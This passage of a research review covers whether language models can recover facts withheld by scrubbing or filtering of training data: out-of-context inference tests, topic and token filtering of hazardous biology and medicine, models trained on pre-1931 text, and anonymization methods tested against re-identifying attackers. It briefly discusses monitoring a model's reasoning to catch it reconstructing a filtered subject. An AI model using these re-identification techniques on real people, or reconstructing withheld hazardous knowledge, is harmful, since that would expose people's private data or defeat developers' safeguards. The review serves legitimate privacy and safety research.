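In the last test, the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot. One set of documents linked the company to Pangolin and another linked Pangolin to German, so the model had to connect the two. The researchers attributed the 6% to noise in the scoring. With one prompt, however, GPT-3 answered in German most of the time when it had to combine two facts, which would be hard to explain unless it had combined them.

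Newer models would probably score higher than these old ones, but the effect of paraphrasing is still informative. Training on 300 identical copies of a description did not teach the model to act on it, while training on 300 different wordings sometimes did. With paraphrases, even the smallest models learned to recall a description, but acting on it was harder. A clue that occurs once in a corpus is therefore much less likely to contribute to an inference than one that appears in many documents in different words.

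The order of words can matter too. After training on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014", a model did not become more likely to give Smith's name when asked who the mayor was. A scrubbed note describes a person without the name, so a model trained on text that puts the name before the description may fail to identify the person. Treutlein and colleagues did not find this problem with functions, which their model could invert, but there the model could use arithmetic it had already learned.

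A model that had read about Ingrid Solberg, a retired harbor pilot, in training would need abduction, or inference to the best explanation, to recognize her in a scrubbed note given in a prompt. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested a simple version of this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They fine-tuned both on descriptions of three invented chatbots, then showed them examples of one chatbot's answers without its name and asked each model for its own name.

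Given at least one example answer in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. But it did so 49% of the time with no examples, so the examples account for only part of the 84%. It failed to recognize the other two chatbots, one that always answered yes-or-no questions wrongly and one that used words beginning with vowels. GPT-4o mini recognized none of the three. A model that can't reliably match three chatbots to their descriptions would probably do badly with thousands of patients, at least when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning or searching.

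Imran and colleagues suggest two explanations for the success with Pangolin. The model may have taken two hidden steps, inferring "answers in German" from the examples and then inferring the name from that behavior. Or training may simply have placed the name and the behavior close together in the model's internal representation, so that one activates the other. Only the two-step process would let a model make further inferences, such as whether its name is that of an amphibian.

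### True and false associations

If association is enough, a model should connect unrelated facts as readily as related ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They invented people and gave each one a pair of facts, such as a city and a language. The training data included both facts for 20% of the people and only the first fact for the rest, and the models had to supply the second.

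Some pairs of facts matched reality, such as living in Paris and speaking French, while others were arbitrary, such as living in a certain country and coding in Java. If the programming language is always Java when the training data gives both facts about someone from that country, a model may conclude that Raul, who lives there too, also codes in Java. The researchers measured the expected answer's rank among ten candidates, where 0 is the top and a random order would average 4.5.

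| Pair of facts | Best model's average rank | Worst model's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and color | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

The models learned real pairs best, probably because these matched what they had already learned. But most models also learned the arbitrary pairs, sometimes from as few as four people per pair.

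To explain this, Huang and colleagues analyzed a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers store associations in the product of two matrices. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then favors solutions with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the product's singular values. Roughly speaking, this means reusing a few shared patterns instead of storing each person's facts separately. The researchers prove that, for a person whose second fact was missing from the training data, the model scores the expected answer above every alternative by at least

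min{√(m_train / m_test), 1}

Here m_train is the number of people per pair with both facts in the training data, and m_test is the number with only the first. On the same scale, the lead for facts the model trained on is at least 1. When m_train is 20 and m_test is 80, the lead for missing facts is at least 0.5. If the network stores the associations in one matrix instead of two, it can represent the same answers, but after training it scores all the possible second facts equally.

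The formula does not depend on whether one fact causes the other. The proof covers only a one-layer network under simplifying assumptions, so its explanation is plausible but not established for large models.

Huang and colleagues call the arbitrary conclusions hallucinations. This is debatable because the pattern in their training data had no exceptions, so a careful statistician might also have guessed that Raul codes in Java. The main danger is that a model will generalize from a coincidence in a small group. If a scrubber removed HIV status from most notes but missed it in four, and those four patients happened to share an occupation, a model might attribute HIV to everyone else in that occupation, which would sound like recovered information but be false for most of them.

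### Models trained from scratch

All these models had learned from ordinary text before the experiments began. Later work with such models has found broader inferences of the same kind. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century bird names, and it began to act as if it were from that century in other ways. Removing dates from old documents would leave clues like these names in place.

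Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to remove every statement of one fact from a large natural corpus, train a large model from scratch on the rest, and then ask it for the fact. Two studies from 2026 did train models from scratch, but they used small transformers and artificial data.

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on statements about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or whether two lines between cities cross. The statements identified the cities only by codes and gave no coordinates. Models that learned several kinds of statement developed an internal map of the world, and Park could read each city's position from it with a simple linear formula. The models had reconstructed information that no document stated and that they had not known before. They couldn't have named any of the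 cities, however, because the documents contained no place names.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned a model on one kind of statement about them at a time. After training on angles, the model could use the cities in other kinds of question, but after training on distances, it could answer only distance questions. GPT-3.5, by contrast, had been trained on distances and directions to City 50337 and could then identify the city's food as French. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about City 50337 under another name, while the Atlantic cities were new to Park's model. But the models also differed enormously in size and training, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

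Chance plays a large part in how well a model generalizes from fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small models on the same kind of data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the documents. All the models predicted the training data about equally well. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new kind of question about cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that combined cities from both groups. The models' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%.

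In another version, no document in the original training data connected a city in the Americas with one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Yang and Park later fine-tuned the models on documents that supplied the missing connections, but the maps stayed separate. The models could answer the mixed questions only after the researchers trained them to imitate the internal representations of a model that had learned both groups of cities together.

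If large models behave the same way, documents that connect two subjects may reveal more when they are in the original training data than when a developer adds them later. Testing one model may also be an unreliable way to predict what the next can do, because a developer could train again on exactly the same documents and get a model that makes a withheld connection the first one couldn't.

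## What a model knows when a whole subject is filtered out

If scattered clues can reveal a fact, a developer can go further and remove every document about the subject, which is called topic filtering. Suppose a developer removes all text about harbor pilots, who board large ships and guide them into port, but keeps text about ships, weather and harbors. A model trained on what remains might work out that a captain entering a port for the first time would want help from someone who knows the channel. It couldn't work out that this person is called a pilot, or what the help costs in Duluth.

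Some of a subject's facts can be inferred from neighboring subjects, but others, such as names, prices and experimental results, often can't be inferred from anything else in the corpus. The subject's boundary is also hard to draw. A history of Duluth, for example, will probably have a page about its pilots.

### Withholding hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that lack biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They used harmless facts from the same areas of research as a stand-in for that knowledge.

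Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that Llama 3.3 70B had listed from 24,453 documents on these areas. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on 198,184 labeled documents determined which of the other 8% to remove.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document the search had flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more specialized text. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

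These shares are much larger than the subject's own share of the text. When the classifier removed only documents that it rated more likely than not to be on the subject, it took out 0.94% of the main training text. The strictest filter removed about nine times as much, so it probably also took out a good deal of ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test with four possible answers to each question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that gives the model one answer at a time. The answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length, counts as its choice.

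| Model | Options shown together | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Search only, both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Search, with classifier in final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Search and classifier, both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | – |

Filtering removed nearly all of the models' advantage over guessing when they couldn't compare the options, but at most half of it when they could. Clues in the wording of the options are a likelier explanation for most of this difference than general biology or documents that the filter missed. The filtered models may have used that knowledge too, but it should have helped whether or not they could compare the options.

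Another result supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about the subject to the training text, hoping to suppress any remaining knowledge, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False documents shouldn't teach true answers. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the topic to exploit patterns in the questions.

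General ability hardly changed, and the filtered models could still understand the subject when someone explained it to them. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of papers on the withheld biology, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, so a model with a search engine could recover whatever is public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could use this by giving only trusted users access to a database of the withheld material.

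Filtering had little knowledge to remove, because the researchers trained their models only until they passed 50% on the original test, which is not far above the 46% for always choosing the longest answer. The researchers expect filtering to work for precise facts that come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing toxic text, which a model can acquire without precise knowledge.

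### Removing medicine and keeping biology

A filter that works on documents must keep or remove a whole page, even if only one sentence is about the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject. One of their sample pages is about hydroponic farming but mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

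Filtering by token requires a label for every token, and no suitable labels existed, so Rathi and Radford created them using a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down a model's internal state into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They applied it to Google's Gemma 2 9B, had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, and kept about 600.

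A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features at least four standard deviations above the average. It also counted if it activated one feature at any strength and was next to a token already labeled medical. This lets the label spread from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter".

Labeling the entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so they labeled a sample and trained a small classifier on it. The classifier read the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" is about an illness or a computer. Its F1 score was 0.894.

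They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In another, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder, which is like sanitizing text to remove a subject instead of a person.

Among models that had equal difficulty predicting medical text, those trained on text filtered by token predicted biology papers better than those trained on text filtered by document. Filtering by token also hurt the prediction of medical text more. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For filtering by document, the figure was about 1/30.

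The figure of 7,000 is probably an extrapolation. In the kind of training they used, computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so their smallest model would have used about 1/870 as much as the largest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the computation would be smaller than any they trained.

On two sets of medical exam questions, from India and the United States, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. They matched the unfiltered model on general science and other subjects, except that filtering by token slightly reduced accuracy in biology. Claude rated their answers to common health questions as about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, and one answer began by saying that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

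When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Medical tokens that the filter misses are the counterpart of residual identifiers, and a model can learn from them directly, without having to infer anything.

### Can a model derive medicine from biology?

When a model trained on filtered data gives a wrong answer, it may lack the premises, or it may have them but be unable to reach the answer without intermediate steps. In the same way, a person who knows how to multiply but has never seen the answer to 48 × 37 will probably get it wrong if they have to reply at once, but can work out that it is 1,776 with a pencil and a minute.

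Rathi and Radford's models were trained on plenty of biology but still scored at chance on medical exams. This is good evidence that they couldn't recall medicine or derive it when answering directly. It is weaker evidence about whether medical knowledge follows from biology.

Much of medicine doesn't follow from biology. It may take a clinical trial to show which of two drugs a doctor should try first, and the drugs' names are mostly arbitrary. Exam questions are full of such names, so even a model that had worked out how a disease develops might not recognize it in a question, just as the model in the harbor example would not know the word "pilot".

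The filter also removed text connecting biology to disease, since the classifier would tend to remove words about disease from biology papers. The remaining training data contained most of the premises needed to reason about disease but lacked most of the examples of how to apply them.

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models in predicting medical text widened as the models grew. If larger models were starting to derive medicine, that gap should have narrowed. This is limited evidence against derivation, though, because names and stock phrases count heavily in predicting medical text, and the largest model was far smaller than the ones people now use for difficult reasoning.

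Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from a few passages that slipped through the filter, or from examples found with a search tool. They argue that filtering would still be useful because such a model would have to reason at length about the withheld subject, and a program monitoring its written reasoning would have more chances to notice what it was doing.

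A filtered model can also distinguish the removed subject from others. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal states of filtered and unfiltered models. The classifiers for the filtered models separated medical tokens from others almost as well as the one for the unfiltered model, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

### Independent of the documents but not of the subject

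Complete filtering can leave zero mutual information between a model and the removed documents, but the model may still know about the subject of those documents, as Rosati and colleagues pointed out.

Suppose a developer keeps documents that teach addition and removes a random sample of worked multiplications, such as 17 × 6 = 102. The trained model contains no information about which multiplications were in the sample, but if it can add reliably, it can get 102 by adding six 17s. Now suppose the removed documents are reports on clinical trials whose results can't be inferred from the remaining text. The mutual information between the model and the removed documents is again zero, but this time the model can't work out the missing results.

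The zero is correct whether or not the model can reconstruct the subject, so it confirms only that the filter worked.

Rosati and colleagues also examine a stricter standard, which requires the model's internal representation of a question to be independent of the right answer. No method of reading such a representation can do better than guessing from how common each answer is. A low test score doesn't show that a model meets this standard, because the representation may contain information that the model isn't using. The standard also applies only to a particular representation. A model that writes out intermediate steps and rereads the question forms new representations, which may contain the answer.

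Neither kind of independence determines how quickly a model would learn the subject if someone later trained it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models learned it slowly. Rosati and colleagues tested the same models and dispute that the missing information alone made them slow.

### Models that stop at a date

Developers can also withhold knowledge by training a model only on text from before a certain year. If they date the documents correctly, the cutoff should exclude every document about later discoveries, so they don't have to identify those documents by subject.

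Filtering out a whole subject has proved difficult. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The larger model still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

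Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a model might have inferred his name from text of the time, but not the titles of laws that Congress had not yet passed. Exact names, like telephone numbers, are strong evidence that the information was in the training text. Levine and colleagues suggest that some documents were misdated and others were old books with modern introductions or footnotes. They also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts.

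Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits. Teaching the model to answer questions could also have leaked modern information, because the usual training examples are modern. They therefore took the answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this".

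A check of the models' cutoffs measured their surprisal for 2,344 historical events. Surprisal here is −log₂ of the probability that a model assigns to a description of the event and its year, divided by the description's length in bytes. Models trained on historical text had higher surprisal for events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's surprisal changed little across the centuries.

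Greater surprise at events after a model's cutoff does not by itself show that the model knows nothing about them. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, reports that surprise at later events also rises in models of old text without such a cutoff, including a GPT-2 model whose training collection contained the history used in the test. Later periods bring new vocabulary and new kinds of events, so the surprise may come from the wording even when the training data covered the event.

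Models sometimes answer questions even when they lack the relevant knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas, and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. A user who didn't know the subject could mistake such an answer for recovered knowledge.

### From old physics to new physics

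In February 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a test of this kind for artificial general intelligence. Developers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to a Chinese newspaper report on recent attempts, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), no model has come close to a discovery on that scale.

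The most direct attempt used an earlier cutoff. Independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get quantum mechanics and relativity from it. Hla gave the model descriptions of experimental results such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and, for general relativity, Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, and 张 reports that it tended to imitate the phrasing of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related.

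This failure is weak evidence of what a stronger model could derive. Luo and colleagues gave several historical models questions from school science tests, where guessing is right about 25% of the time. One of the models, the pre-1900 GPT-1900, appears to be the base version of Hla's model.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
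| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that can't reliably answer questions written for schoolchildren is unlikely to discover quantum mechanics. But some questions are unfair to models trained on old text because they assume modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues compared talkie, one such model, with a model of the same design trained on modern text with the same amount of computation. Removing the unfair questions roughly halved the gap between their scores. The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to errors in the scanned text and to the range of topics that old documents cover.

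They also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They put a few sample programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 tries per problem. The models solved a few problems, either with one-line programs or by making small changes to one of the samples, and performance rose slowly with model size. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoding function, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign. This is a modest success, but the model did combine the examples with the fact that subtraction undoes addition, which it had already learned.

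Some researchers think size won't be enough for physics. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not come up with the premises. There was too little data in 1911 to find them by generalizing, and they can't be deduced because they are the starting point. Einstein formed them by abduction, and Zahavy believes models need some experience of a simulated physical world to do the same.

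An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues fits this view. They trained an AI model on many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, but the laws it came up with differed from one system to another, and all were wrong. But one specialized model's failure doesn't prove that language models are incapable of such a step in principle.

Hassabis's test may also require a smaller leap than it seems. In 1907 Einstein published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A corpus that ends in 1911 could therefore contain one of the main premises of general relativity. Much of the remaining work was mathematical, which is where current models are strongest.

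### Giving the model time to reason

In May 2026, an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. No training document could have contained the disproof. Mullainathan calls the result a genuine conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force, though the system built on ideas already in the literature. Low scores from filtered models that answer immediately therefore don't reliably indicate what current systems could derive when they can reason at length and use tools.

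It is hard to give a model that ability without also giving it modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers during training, and they concede that this made its behavior less true to its period. An early version ended up answering in the style of internet lists. Old text is also limited. In April 2026, they estimated they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

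*The Einstein Test*, an opinion article, proposes a more formal procedure. Developers would submit their system's design and training method to a testing team. A committee would then choose a historical breakthrough and supply a dataset with everything known before it and nothing after. The system could train on this dataset and consult it again during the test. Keeping the breakthrough secret until then would stop developers from tailoring their system to it. Someone would still have to assemble a clean dataset and train a capable model on it.

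The alternative is to start with a capable modern model and remove knowledge from it. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a known result along with everything that leads to it, including paraphrases, intermediate results and longer chains of reasoning. The model would then get basic axioms and tools and try to derive the result again. In mathematics, a proof checker could verify the answer. In programming, hidden tests could show whether the model had reinvented an algorithm. The paper reports no experiments.

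The proposal would separate recall from derivation if the model really forgets what is removed. Yang notes that existing methods often suppress knowledge without removing it, and that models can sometimes rebuild a removed fact by another route. Deciding what to remove is also difficult. A theorem follows from the axioms, so removing everything that implies it would remove the axioms too, and no reasoner could then derive it. But if the experimenters keep too many intermediate results, the last step becomes trivial.

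A developer who wants to keep a subject secret faces the same difficulty. In mathematics, filtering out a theorem can only make a model slower to find it, unless the developer also removes the premises. Medicine and laboratory biology depend much more on experimental results, which a model often can't work out by reasoning. But 张 reports that some research teams are building systems that choose experiments and have robots carry them out. Such a system might obtain a withheld result by repeating the experiment.

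## What stronger sanitization prevents and what it costs

A hospital wants to share what its notes contain about illness and hide only whose illness it was, so topic filtering doesn't suit it. To hide the clues that ordinary scrubbing leaves, it can mask more words or rewrite the revealing passages. It can also keep the notes private and release only a model trained on them, or artificial notes that a model has written. All of these methods lose some of what made the notes worth sharing, and ordinary scrubbing has usually lost some of it already.

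### The cost of ordinary scrubbing

Aghakasiri and colleagues tested scrubbers on 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and 204 Canadian letters referring patients to rheumatologists. They filled the gaps in both collections with invented identifiers, so they knew what each scrubber should remove. They then randomly selected 500 wrong removals by each scrubber, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each one changed clinical information.

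The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of harmful removals by the scrubber's total number of wrong removals and dividing by the number of documents.

| Collection | Scrubber | Wrong removals that changed clinical information | Clinical changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Deidentify (tagger plus patterns) | 4% | 4 |
| | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 3% | 4 |
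| | Llama 3.3, prompted | 18% | 2 |
| MIMIC-III | Deidentify | 89% | 14 |
| | ClinicalBERT | 53% | 4 |
| | Llama 3.3, prompted | 50% | 13 |

On the letters, Llama had the highest share of harmful mistakes but probably did the least damage, because it made far fewer mistakes. It wrongly removed 2,404 words, compared with 18,485 for Deidentify and 29,609 for ClinicalBERT with Presidio. ClinicalBERT's good result on MIMIC-III may overstate its performance, since it had trained on that collection. Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinical changes as high-impact.

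Hospitals can't have physicians check every note, so they need an automatic measure of lost content. An existing one compares the diagnosis codes that a program assigns to a note before and after scrubbing. It misses lost details, such as a test result or a past operation, that can affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. It didn't track expert judgments in either collection, with correlations of −0.34 on the letters and 0.04 on MIMIC-III. Aghakasiri and colleagues had Llama 3 compare short passages instead, which raised the correlations to 0.78 and 0.40. They tested both measures on only ten notes from each collection.

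### Masking until a model can't pick the person

A scrubber removes certain types of string, whether or not they would help anyone identify the patient. Morris, Chiu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Text Deidentification*, removed whatever helped a model pick out the person. They used the opening text of Wikipedia biographies, and trained a model to match a partly masked biography to the right one of 728,321 profiles. Their program then sanitizes a text in a loop:

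1. It tries masking each remaining word, and checks how much probability the model still gives to the right person.
2. It keeps the mask that lowers this probability most.
3. If the right person is no longer among the model's top K candidates, it stops. Otherwise, it returns to the first step.

The researchers scored the result with three other neural models and a word-matching search program. They counted a text as re-identified if any of the four picked the right person.

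| Method | Words masked | Texts re-identified |
|---|---|---|
| Mask all named entities | 27.3% | 79.7% |
| Mask every word that is also in the profile | 32.1% | 31.9% |
| Attacker-guided loop, small K | 24.2% | 22.8% |
| Attacker-guided loop, larger K | 35.9% | 4.4% |
| Attacker-guided loop, largest K | 43.5% | 0.0% |

The loop used slightly fewer masks than the named-entity method and left less than a third as many people identifiable. It masked clues that no list of identifier types would include, such as "She" and "women's" in the biography of a Japanese fencer. In another text, it masked "American" and the "an" before it, which would have hinted that the next word started with a vowel.

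Morris and colleagues had to mask almost half the words in the biographies to reduce re-identification to zero. This cut the text's compressed size, a rough measure of how much information it contains, by 40%. They did not test whether anyone could still use the masked biographies for a practical task.

The program also needs a profile of each person, and it can hide only what the profile lets the model recognize. Hospitals can build profiles from their detailed records, but those records may not mention a patient's hobbies.

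The stopping rule is weaker than it may seem. With K = 8, the loop stops as soon as the right person drops out of the top eight candidates, so that person may well be ninth. An attacker who had the same model and knew the rule could start with the ninth candidate. The masks also preserve the number of words. Morris and colleagues show examples in which their models identified someone from text with at least 95% of the words masked, using little more than word counts and punctuation.

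### Rewriting the clues

A program can also replace a revealing detail with a vaguer one. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, have one language model guess the author's attributes and point to the words behind each guess. A model then rewrites those passages in more general terms, and the guessing starts again on the new version. Here is how two rounds might go for an invented sentence by Ingrid Solberg:

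| Stage | Text | What a model might guess |
|---|---|---|
| Original | After thirty years of guiding grain ships in under the lift bridge, I retired, and now my sister drives me to cardiology. | Harbor pilot, Duluth, in her sixties |
| After round one | After decades of guiding ships into port, I retired, and now my sister drives me to cardiology. | Harbor pilot, a port city, over 55 |
| After round two | After a long career, I retired, and now my sister drives me to cardiology. | Older adult |

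The first rewrite removes the references to grain and the bridge, which together pointed to Duluth. The reference to ships still makes the occupation obvious, so the second rewrite removes that too. The sentence still mentions the heart trouble and the sister, but a researcher studying illness among harbor pilots could no longer use it.

Staab and colleagues tested their method with 13 language models and found that it beat commercial tools on privacy and usefulness. In a study with 50 people, readers also preferred the rewritten texts.

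A later comparison suggests that the advantage depends on the attribute. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, tested several methods on Reddit-style posts. Their method, IntentAnony, infers a message's purpose and keeps the details needed for it. In a post asking for advice about a divorce, for example, it might keep the marriage but generalize the city. The table shows how often a model guessed each attribute correctly.

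| Attribute | Original | Azure scrubber | Staab and colleagues | IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Occupation | 57% | 35% | 23% | 20% |
| Sex | 89% | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| Income | 74% | 76% | 68% | 75% |
| All eight attributes | 65% | 41% | 37% | 35% |
| Usefulness score | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The scrubber was enough for most locations, probably because these posts tended to name places outright. Rewriting helped more with occupation, which people reveal by describing what they do. None of the methods did much to hide sex or income. Both have few possible values, so a model would often be right by guessing, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often. No rewriting can push accuracy below the accuracy of guessing for an attacker who knows the most common answer.

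The usefulness score combines ratings of meaning, readability and invented content with the amount of original wording kept. IntentAnony scored highest, but this may be partly because it protects less. On a second collection, of synthetic comments, it scored 0.92 for usefulness, compared with 0.72 for the older method, but the attacker correctly guessed 41% of attributes after IntentAnony and 33% after the older method.

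### Rewriting against an attacker who can search

The 53 Anthropic interviews that Li and colleagues had matched to one person or a small group are a harder test, because the attacker can look up details on the web. Li and colleagues built a method called AURA for this case. A model with web search first lists the details in each interview that could identify the speaker, in addition to eight standard attributes such as age and occupation. AURA uses the guess-and-rewrite loop only to find which passages need to change. It then masks those passages, writes several sets of replacements and keeps the set that reveals the least about the speaker.

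To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each speaker's background with things the speaker had said. A language model then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Fact pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
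| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Guess-and-rewrite loop | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with Qwen3.5-35B | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |

The detailed instructions listed what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model seems to have preserved too much. Anyone who asks a chatbot to anonymize an interview could get either result, depending on how they word the request.

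AURA's better privacy comes mainly from its longer list of details to hide. When the researchers limited it to the older loop's eight attributes and used the same language model for both, attackers identified an average of 10.7 people with AURA and 11 with the older loop. AURA still kept 6.4 percentage points more of the fact pairs, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 12.7.

Most of the information AURA loses is about who held which opinion. When facts about what people said were considered on their own, 97.5% were still recoverable. A researcher could still report what professionals think of AI, but would have more trouble comparing the views of different groups, such as chemists and novelists.

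### Counting people instead of strings

Most of these tests measure protection for only one person per text, the author or speaker. But Solberg's note also mentions her sister, and a court ruling may involve an applicant, several witnesses and a judge. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores protection for every person in a text. Its dataset has 7,040 labeled facts about 1,712 people in 144 court rulings and 531 synthetic online texts. The facts fall into 15 types, from passport numbers to sex.

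Let Oᵢ be the number of facts about person i that the original text reveals, and Aᵢ the number that a model can still infer after sanitization. For N people, there are two scores:

Collective protection = 1 − ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ

Individual protection = (1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ/Oᵢ)

Suppose a note reveals eight facts about Solberg and two about her sister, and after sanitization a model can still infer two of Solberg's and both of her sister's. Collective protection is 1 − 4/10, or 60%. Individual protection is the average of 75% for Solberg and 0% for her sister, or 37.5%. Individual protection is lower because it gives both people equal weight, whereas the sister's two facts make up only a fifth of the collective score.

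In the court rulings, a trained tagger masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers everywhere they occurred, but collective protection was only 33%. The collective score gives a person's sex the same weight as their passport number, and a ruling will often reveal sex, nationality and role in the case without naming anyone, so the low score doesn't mean that an attacker could identify two thirds of the people. Oh et al. acknowledge the equal weighting and recommend analyzing the more sensitive facts separately.

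The scores are more informative for comparing methods. Oh and colleagues ran the guess-and-rewrite loop on the rulings to protect the applicant. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the rewriter, the loop protected 47% of the applicants' facts but only 36% of everyone's, so it protected less than 36% of the other people's facts. A single request to redact personal information worked better. With GPT-4.1, it protected 67% of everyone's facts, while the loop protected 36%.

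The loop worked best on the short online texts, with collective protection of 87%. Many of these texts describe the author's own life, so hiding the author's details tends to hide the family's too. The court results are probably a better guide to long hospital notes that mention relatives and doctors. The loop might do better on such notes if it ran separately for each person.

### Does the protection hold against a better model?

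Attacker-guided masking and rewriting both stop when a particular model fails to guess, but another model might still be able to use the remaining clues. When Morris and colleagues masked biographies until one model's top guess was wrong, a similar model with a different design still picked the right person for 60.5% of them. Using a larger K as a safety margin reduced the rate to zero for all four test attackers, but it also meant masking more words.

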